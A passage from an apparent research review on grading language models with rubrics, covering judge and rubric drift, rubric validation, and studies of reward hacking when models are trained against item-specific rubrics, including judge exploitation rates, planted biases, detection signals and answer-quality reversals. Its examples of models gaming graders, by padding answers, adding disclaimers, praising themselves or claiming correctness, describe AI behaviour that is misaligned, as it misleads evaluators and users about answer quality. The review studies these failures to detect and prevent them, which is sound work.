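With these rules, nine of ten series stayed within 5 points of their starting quality. In the tenth, the rules accepted a rewritten check as new, and the share of correct reports that passed ended at 58% instead of 75%. The rules need labeled reports, and a model's own tests could not replace them. In another experiment, a model wrote 72 test reports with intended verdicts. The judge agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round, but the rubric continued to fail 94% of the correct reports.

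Ordinary validation can miss such changes too. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) found that rubric edits can pass validation on a benchmark yet lower a judge's accuracy in a target domain by up to 27.9%.

### Which changes does a tailored rubric limit or hide?

In Asgari and colleagues' main task, a judge's own strictness had little effect when it graded with specific checks. The three judges gave the same answer on 97–98% of the checks. When they instead used a generic five-point scale and a pass required the top score, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%.

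All three judges were Claude models of the same generation. The disagreements between Claude and Gemini in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison suggest that switching to a judge from another company could make more difference. Tailored rubrics probably help most when their criteria name a plain fact. None of these studies tested the question directly by following one judge through several versions with both generic and item-specific rubrics.

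Tailoring can make rubric changes harder to notice. An edit to a generic rubric affects every item, so the average may move visibly. But if a reviser makes 50 of a benchmark's 5,000 tailored rubrics so strict that scores on those items fall by 40 points, the overall average drops by only 0.4 points. Similarly, if the people writing rubrics for new items have become more demanding, the lower scores look like evidence that the new questions are harder.

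A rubric can also stay the same when it ought to change. If regulators lowered the recommended dose from 10 to 8 mg per kilogram, the old rubric would still reward 500 mg for the 50 kg user, and its scores would look steady. People's expectations also rise, and a fixed rubric would not reflect that. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of answers from models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend on other unchanged pairs reduced the rise to 0.19 points, so most of it came from stricter voters.

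### A fixed set of answers

A developer can detect most of these changes by keeping a set of answers with human verdicts and grading them again whenever the judge or a rubric changes. Suppose the old judge's stored scores average 62, while the new judge averages 60 with the old rubrics and 52 with the new ones. The change of judge then accounts for 2 points of the fall and the new rubrics for 8. This works even if the old judge is no longer available, as happened with Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study.

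The set should contain correct answers as well as flawed ones. One of Asgari and colleagues' model-written rubrics passed only 5.6% of correct reports, yet it would be 89% accurate on a set in which nine of ten reports were flawed. To show what the rubric is missing, the set also needs correct answers in unusual forms and answers with faults that no criterion mentions, each judged by a person without the rubric. It should include ordinary answers too, because deliberately constructed ones can exaggerate a shift. Zhang and Yang's new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one on a set made up partly of deliberately constructed proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader sample.

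With item-specific rubrics, the labeled answers used to check the judge also have to cover the items whose rubrics have changed. Asgari and colleagues tried approving rubric revisions whenever verdicts on four of the 12 systems stayed about the same. One revision changed no verdicts on those four systems but lowered the share of correct answers passed from 96% to 71% on the other eight. For a benchmark with thousands of rubrics, the practical solution is to use a general set of labeled answers when the judge changes, plus a few for each rubric that someone edits.

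The number of answers to grade with both versions depends on the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's data, grading the same 20 essays with both versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. Developers should compare the order and spread of the scores as well as the average, because the average alone would not have revealed the Mistral judge's failure. If the judge uses a rubric, they should also compare the false-positive and false-negative rates for each criterion.

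Teams that monitor a product continuously need a statistical test designed for repeated checking. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new result. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Li's alternative regularly sends human-labeled answers to the current judge and uses a test that allows for repeated checks. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge, not the product. The method identified a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash as a change of judge in all 60 runs.

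Experts have to regrade part of the set from time to time without seeing the earlier human verdicts, because those verdicts can't show whether the facts or people's expectations have since changed.

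## What happens when a model is trained to score well on an item-specific rubric?

The model's rubric score rises, but its answers do not always improve. If a weak judge supplies the reward, the model increasingly gives answers that the judge credits by mistake. A strong judge makes far fewer of these mistakes. Even so, when other AI judges compared medical answers without seeing the rubrics, they usually preferred the ones the model had written before training.

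Most of this evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from the RubricHub collection.

The four training runs covered each combination of two subjects, medicine and science, and two AI judges, with otherwise identical settings. In each run, the judge supplied the reward. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The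 strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% in both subjects.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

With the weak judge, GPT-4o mini, the two sets of scores soon diverged. The weak judge's scores rose sharply throughout training. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 25% of the available points to 38% by step 250, then stopped improving. Its score for the science answers rose from 30% to 36%, then also stopped improving.

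To measure how much of the new credit was false, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and counted a new credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

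For example, suppose the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria between steps 75 and 100. If all three panel members reject 90 of them, the exploitation rate is 45%.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

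Larger models had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise even if the judge gives no more false credit than before. Suppose that between two early checkpoints the model meets 60 new criteria and the judge wrongly credits another 40, a rate of 40%. If the model later meets only 20 new criteria between checkpoints and the judge again wrongly credits 40, the rate is 67%. This may explain some of the increase in the table. But GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had stalled, so false credit must also have been accumulating.

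The panel makes mistakes too. On answers that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80. When the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B has credited, the panel may well be wrong, so GPT-OSS-120B's true rate of false credit could be lower than the rate in the table.

GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 against the experts' medical grades and 74.5 against their science grades, only about four to six points below the strong judge. In training, it gave roughly seven times as many false credits as the strong judge. The two comparisons don't match exactly, because the expert-graded answers came from older GPT-4 models and were graded with different rubrics. Still, a judge that looks acceptable on a fixed set of answers can do much worse once a model is training against it.

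HealthBench provided a check with physician-written rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1. On a fixed set of 1,000 questions, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then declined to 0.277 by step 450, still well above its starting score. These scores imply that it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports 25%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar peak near step 240 in newer Qwen3 models trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

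### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations for each and described what had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "States the 500 mg dose and the six-hour gap between doses" | "Take 500 mg." |
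| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Warns against doubling up after a missed dose" | "Take each dose at the usual time." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Advises asking a pharmacist before adding other medicines" | "A pharmacist can suggest a cheaper brand." |

The first type occurred even though the instructions told the judge to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it. The judge also graded all the criteria in one request, which can make weaker judges less accurate.

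All three mistakes reward incomplete answers, which are often easier to write. Mentioning a pharmacist in passing, for example, takes less knowledge than giving the right advice about one.

The proportions hardly changed during training or between the weak and strong judges. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these mistakes reflect basic limits of grading with rubrics rather than one model's weaknesses. That may be right, but the same two models described and sorted every case, and their biases could have made the proportions look more alike than they were.

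### Which biases does a model find?

In an ordinary training run, researchers can't easily tell which of a judge's many biases the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting one bias at a time. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One grades the answer normally on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other checks only for a planted feature:

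training reward = normal score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

Wang and colleagues planted each of four features in two question sets and trained the small model Qwen3-4B on each of the eight combinations. The features were certain words or phrases, a warm closing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part layout. The question sets were HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of writing instructions.

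The model exploited the bias in six of the eight cases. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step where the training reward had diverged from the normal score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these two conditions and used the step that came up most often.

| Questions | Planted feature | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
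|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain phrases | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | – | never |
| HealthBench | Three-part layout | – | never |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. If 25% of good answers and 40% of bad ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.5. Within each set of questions, the model exploited features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so features found mainly in bad answers get less reinforcement.

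Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, and the feature's initial frequency may also matter. A model that never praises itself never receives the bonus, so training has nothing to reinforce. The researchers suggest that two of the biases went unexploited because the features they reward were rare.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly, but the three-part layout took much longer to become common. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time with the other three but only 66% with the layout. Patterns that are hard for the model to write apparently also take longer to exploit.

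The damage varied with the planted bias. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1. The models that exploited phrases or warm closings scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they lost most of the benefit of training but did no worse than the untrained model.

A bonus of 0.5 is very large compared with one false credit, which is worth only 0.04 in a rubric with 25 equally weighted criteria. Reducing the bonus for certain phrases on HealthBench to 0.3, the smallest value tested, delayed the start of exploitation from step 91 to step 133. CHERRL therefore resembles a judge with a strong general preference more than one that misreads a single criterion. A judge with such a preference might, for example, become lenient on many criteria when an answer sounds confident.

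Since Wang and colleagues knew roughly when exploitation began, they could also test ways of detecting it. They gave an AI agent the questions, rubrics, answers and overall scores, but not the separate normal scores. The agent compared answers from early and late in training to find a suspicious pattern, then searched for the step where it emerged. In four of the six runs, its estimate fell within the range given by the different thresholds, and in the other two it was five or six steps early. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

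### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a signal that needs no judge at all. It measures how close the model's ordinary answers have come to the answers it would write if it could see the rubric:

1. For each of 300 test questions, they add the rubric to the model's instructions and have it write ten answers.
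2. They calculate the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers, first with the rubric in its instructions and then with only the question.
3. They subtract the first figure from the second and average the result over all the answers.

The self-internalization gap is the average log-probability per token that a model gives an answer without seeing the rubric, minus the average when it sees the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric. For example, if the average is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, so each token is about 26% less likely, on average, when the model can't see the rubric.

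The signal works because even the untrained model could follow a rubric it was shown. Its answers earned 75% of the available points from the panel when its instructions included the medical rubrics, and 25% when they didn't. The rubric-guided answers stayed good throughout training with the weak judge, so they provided a steady target.

With the weak judge, the gap narrowed until about the middle of training, then stopped narrowing or widened again. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's own score could not be used to detect this peak, as it was at or near its maximum at the end of training. The gap and the panel's score had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 in each run, but this is weaker evidence of a link than the matching peaks, since both measures improved during most of training.

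Stopping training when the gap was smallest had a modest benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three model sizes, the checkpoint chosen this way scored at most 0.13 points below the panel's best score. The checkpoint with the highest training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

The signal can't show whether the rubric is good. It compares the model's answers with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so a model that learned a bad rubric perfectly would have a gap near zero. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though AI judges that didn't see the rubrics preferred the original model.

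### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

For this second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three judges therefore reversed their preference on most questions.

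The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric. The last column shows the change when the same trained model answered HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
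| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

After training, the model's answers covered more but grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell with both judges, and fell more with the weak one. Training with the weak judge lowered quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 for the strong judge.

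The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. When judging without the rubric, a majority of the panel preferred the original model on 57% of the questions, excluding ties. The paper links the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but these can't explain the ratings in the table, because the model wasn't trained on them and the judges didn't see them. A likelier reason seems to be that the answers grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length.

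### Why rubrics mostly list things to include

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 RubricHub criteria. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based ones carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

Training with the strong judge raised the share of presence-based criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria that called for a specific factual statement rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. A model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer without knowing the specific facts that these other criteria require.

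With these weights, training penalized errors only weakly. The gain on presence-based criteria added about 13 points to the overall score (0.902 × 14.9). If the model had violated every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only about 4 points (0.086 × 51.6).

A rubric's author can list what a good answer needs, but not every error a bad one might contain. For example, an answer to the 50 kg user could wrongly say that the drug is safe with alcohol.

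The author could instead include one broad criterion, "contains no false statements", but the judge would then need the medical knowledge that the item-specific rubric was supposed to supply. A yes/no criterion also penalizes only the first error. With 26 equally weighted criteria, about the average in this sample, that penalty would be 3.8 points. If a new paragraph met two more criteria but introduced the answer's first false statement, the score would still rise by 3.8 points.

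Checklists used to grade medical exams have a similar bias towards thoroughness, which can penalize experienced doctors. Training a model on a rubric makes the bias more serious because the model keeps adjusting its answers to earn more points.

### Would people also prefer the original model?

Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people compare the original and trained models. The judges who worked without the rubrics still had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, and to count false claims. Under the same instructions, an answer that listed many items and got several wrong "should score lower than a shorter response that is fully accurate." These standards are sensible, but they favor short answers, and a user who wants a thorough answer might choose differently.

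The ratings for factual correctness also depend on the number of errors in an answer. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more factual claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was about the same. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims with one error and another makes 40 with four. Both are 90% accurate, but on the prompt's scale the first would get a 5 and the second a 3. The lower rating is defensible because the second answer exposes the reader to more errors, but it doesn't mean the model became less accurate per claim.

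*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the reversal with newer models. It trained Qwen3-4B with rubric rewards in four domains, three runs per domain, then had two AI judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
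| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine, so that finding does not depend on one judge or one training run. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. The smaller decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found in science is therefore hard to interpret, because the ratings came from GPT-5.4 and another judge might have preferred the trained model. In writing, both judges clearly preferred the trained model.

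The medical result also holds on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, although an AI judge still applied them. The trained Qwen3-4B improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria for individual conversations. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the shared consensus criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the consensus criteria for that case.

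### What causes the decline?

Mahmoud and colleagues observed that presence-based scores, length and false claims rose together during training. They hypothesize that this happened because the rubrics reward additions and rarely penalize errors, but they did not change the rubrics to see whether the answers changed.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, later ran that kind of experiment with the same original model, medical questions from the same collection and the same rubric-free prompt. With an ordinary rubric reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original's 10.6% of the time. When the reward also penalized unnecessary or false statements, the figure rose to 68.0%. On HealthBench, it rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

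This is good evidence that the missing penalties caused most of the reversal that GPT-5.4 measured. But the rubric-free prompt covers conciseness and factual errors, so the new reward trained the model on much of what GPT-5.4 was grading. The result doesn't show whether patients or doctors would prefer the answers.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up separate criteria is part of the problem, because a model can make up for missing the crucial advice by meeting several easy criteria. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

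They then changed the training reward so that a group of criteria earned credit only when an answer met all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' consensus criteria without changing the wording of the criteria, so omissions from the rubric can't be the whole explanation. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the loss either, because cutting the answers by 42% left the score on those criteria about the same.

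### Other rubrics, tasks and models

Models wrote the RubricHub rubrics, and model-written rubrics often miss what experts care about. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on physician-written rubrics in any of their runs. HealthBench gives more weight to absence-based criteria, so training on it might do less harm, but three-quarters of its weight is still on criteria that reward inclusion.

The trained models were also small, and each setting had only one run. The tests on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters covered how they exploit the weak judge, not how they exploit omissions in the rubric. A more capable model might add fewer false statements when it writes a longer answer, but it might also be better at finding a judge's weaknesses. These results therefore don't show whether the problem grows or shrinks with capability.

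Results with somewhat larger models are mixed. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions with fixed rubrics. Its reward on new questions declined while its reward on the training questions stayed high, and its score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 68.6. When they narrowed the questions before training so that the rubrics could specify exactly what to check, the score rose to 76.5.

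*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. Human experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts also judged the plans against rubric items, which may have influenced their overall preference. Still, their preferences are direct evidence that training on rubrics can improve answers.

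Answers don't always get longer, either. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen3 model to follow instructions, using rewards from a Gemini judge. The model's average rubric score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became 33% shorter. Training lasted only 50 steps and each rubric had just four to nine criteria, so the model had fewer opportunities to earn points by adding material.

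## Are item-specific rubrics easier to exploit than generic rubrics or a single score?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. In the closest studies, models trained on item-specific rubrics mostly did better than models trained on a single overall score or a few fixed criteria. However, a larger set of shared criteria worked about as well as physicians' item-specific ones. These studies compared how good the trained models were, not how much of their reward was undeserved, and a reward that is easier to exploit can still produce a better model.

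### Why they might be easier to exploit

An item-specific rubric defines success narrowly, and its gaps, such as the missing criterion about alcohol for the 50 kg user, are the same every time the prompt appears. A judge that gives an overall score can at least lower it for any fault it detects.

Grading each item separately may also distract the judge from the answer as a whole. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by keeping the medical criteria fixed and changing only how the judge used them. With separate verdicts, the model lost 28 points on the physicians' consensus criteria. When the judge instead gave the whole answer one score, the model recovered nearly 40% of that loss.

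A checklist can also stop distinguishing between answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that in one training run, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases. The rubric can't rank these answers, so the model learns from them only through other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty.

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that no list written in advance can anticipate which differences between two answers will matter. Their judge works from a shared set of written principles and derives new criteria for each pair of answers. This avoids fixed gaps that a model could learn to exploit, but the judge may apply different standards to different answers to the same question.

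### Why they might be harder to exploit

Specific facts are harder to fake than a good impression. Confident writing can raise an overall score even when the content is wrong, but it doesn't change whether an answer gives the dose as 500 mg. In an extreme example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), an AI judge without a checklist gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mix of languages. With a checklist, the same judge gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled one 0.

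In most of these experiments, the model also isn't shown the rubrics, so it has few chances to learn that one of them overlooks alcohol. In one experiment described below, training went through 5,000 prompts twice, so each rubric came up only twice.

### What training should exploit

Both arguments suggest that a model will mainly exploit features that many rubrics share. Suppose that advice to see a doctor adds 0.05 to the reward on 40% of prompts. Including it in every answer raises the average reward by 0.02. A false statement that adds 0.5 on one prompt in 10,000 raises the average by only 0.00005, so training reinforces the advice far more strongly.

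Wang and colleagues model the judge's score as the answer's true quality plus a bias and random noise. In their model, the bias depends on the answer but not on the rubric, so a judge that favors long or confident answers will presumably do so whichever rubric it uses.

The exploits researchers have observed fit this pattern, since they all work on many prompts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, safety disclaimers showed the largest gain. The models in *OPD Before RL* earned credit by claiming that their answers were correct. Early checklist-trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

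They can also carry over to criteria that training never used. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* graded answers on the physicians' consensus criteria with two judges, one from the training judge's family and one from another. Before training, the related judge passed answers that the other judge failed on about a quarter of the criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half. The model had apparently learned something that raised its scores with that family of judges in general.

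A generic rubric gives the model more practice at exploiting each criterion, because the same wording applies to every prompt. But it can also include a criterion such as "is concise", which penalizes habits that item-specific rubrics often ignore. So I suspect that exploitability depends less on how specific the rubric is than on whether it penalizes the easiest ways to gain points.

### Errors about the best answers

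This problem is older than rubrics. Developers have long trained language models with reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers and score each new answer with a single number. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when a model trains against such a score for too long. To avoid collecting huge numbers of human labels, it used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimized against the imitations. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose at first and then declined as the model moved further from its starting point.

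Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why mistakes about the best answers do most of the damage. Let u be an answer's score and g(u) the true quality of answers with that score, both ranked from 0 to 1. The ideal result of training is a model whose average true quality is

quality = ∫ g(u) × e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a small β means strong optimization. The factor e^(u/β) makes high-scoring answers more likely after training. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the ratio of a top-scoring answer's probability to a bottom-scoring answer's by about 150. Errors among low-scoring answers hardly matter because the trained model rarely gives those answers.

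The table applies the formula to three judges. One ranks every answer correctly, one reverses the order within the better half, and one reverses it within the worse half. The untrained model's average quality is 0.50.

| Optimization | Correct ranking | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (β = 1) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Strong (β = 0.2) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Very strong (β = 0.02) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

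With weak optimization, the two faulty judges look almost equally good. With very strong optimization, one fault is harmless, while the other removes nearly all the benefit of training. The middle column rises and then falls, as the gold score did in the earlier experiments.

Item-specific rubrics are vulnerable to exploitation because good answers often meet the same criteria. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two strong answers about a blood clot near the brain both scored 18 out of 20. A revised rubric also required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer recommended, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

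In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on medical prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers. In long runs, models trained on the first-draft rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, both in comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 and on HealthBench. Models trained on rubrics that GPT-4.1 had revised after comparing varied, strong answers kept their gains for much longer.

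Training with first-draft rubrics worked no better than training with a learned reward model. In shorter runs, the model trained with these rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger Qwen3 model and scored 0.300 on HealthBench, while the model trained with the reward model won 26.8% and scored 0.304. The model trained with revised rubrics won 34.4% and scored 0.351. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labeled the preferences for the reward model and judged the comparisons, so the HealthBench scores, which use physicians' criteria, are more independent evidence. They suggest that a rubric improves on a single learned score only if it separates good answers from very good ones.

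### Item-specific rubrics against overall ratings

*Rubrics as Rewards* compared several rewards using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same judge, GPT-4o mini. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In the three rubric conditions below, the judge read the item-specific rubric and then rated the whole answer from 1 to 10.

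| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Some of the benefit came from the information in the reference answer. Showing the answer to the judge added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. The paper describes even the weakest rubric condition as significantly better than the rating with a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points.

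In a separate experiment with about 20,000 medical questions, the paper also tested a fixed generic rubric, which covered whether an answer was correct, complete, concise and helpful. It did worse than item-specific rubrics, and the paper attributes this to generic criteria missing what each prompt requires. But a model had written the item-specific rubrics from reference answers, while the judge using the generic rubric had no information from those answers. The result therefore shows the value of that information as well as of specific criteria.

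The test was only partly independent of training. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, but GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and the test, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o mini could have scored higher on the test. The best evidence against this explanation comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where training with item-specific rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 7% over training with overall ratings. That is much smaller than the 31% gain on HealthBench, but a model can't raise a multiple-choice score by exploiting the judge.

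The advantage also varied with the judge. When the researchers repeated the medical training with four judges, item-specific rubrics raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points with the smallest judge, 0.1 with the next smallest, and 0.8 and 2.6 with the other two.

### Checklists against learned reward models

In the checklist study, a large Qwen2.5 model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 everyday user requests and scored answers on every item from 0 to 100. Small programs also checked requirements such as the presence of a particular word. The researchers used the scores to choose the better of two answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer it. For comparison, they chose the better answer using two learned reward models (Skywork and ArmoRM), the same large judge's overall score, or its ratings of four fixed qualities.

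The last two columns of the table use versions of the benchmarks that correct for style or length.

| Reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
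| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Item-specific checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only reward that improved all five results. It did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether an answer follows detailed instructions. On the two general chat benchmarks, Skywork did better than the checklist, and the four fixed qualities did about as well. So the claim in the paper's title holds for following detailed instructions but not for general chat.

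IFEval checks answers with programs instead of AI judges, and the gain there is only 1.3 points. The other benchmarks rely at least partly on AI judges, though these judges apply different criteria from those used in training.

The model also had little opportunity to exploit the judge in this study, because the answer pairs came from the original model and stayed fixed throughout training. In the reinforcement learning used by the other studies, the model keeps writing new answers, so it can find a loophole and use it increasingly often. Even with fixed pairs, early versions produced the overviews mentioned above, so the researchers added one criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

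How the checklists were written also mattered. The large model wrote the successful ones after being shown answers of varying quality and asked how an answer could fail. Training with checklists written from the request alone left the model slightly below its starting score on IFEval (76.9 against 77.3).

### Shared criteria in Health-SCORE

Health-SCORE's 29 shared criteria are a stronger generic alternative to item-specific rubrics than four broad qualities are. A model selects an average of about 11.5 of the 29 for each prompt, close to the 10.5 criteria in a physician's rubric. Each shared criterion therefore applies to about 40% of prompts on average.

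Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with these shared criteria and graded the results with physicians' item-specific rubrics. On new questions about health data, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 when trained with the shared criteria, 0.321 with item-specific rubrics written by GPT-4.1, and 0.278 with a single criterion about following instructions. The shared criteria roughly matched physicians' item-specific rubrics as a reward on these questions, and gave the best results of any reward on CSEDB, a separate set of Chinese clinical cases.

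The selection step was essential. Using all 29 criteria for every prompt lowered the smaller model's score from 0.345 to 0.051. Some criteria, such as "The answer should provide a combination therapy," make no sense for most questions. Because it selects criteria for each prompt, Health-SCORE is partly tailored to the item, even though its wording is generic.

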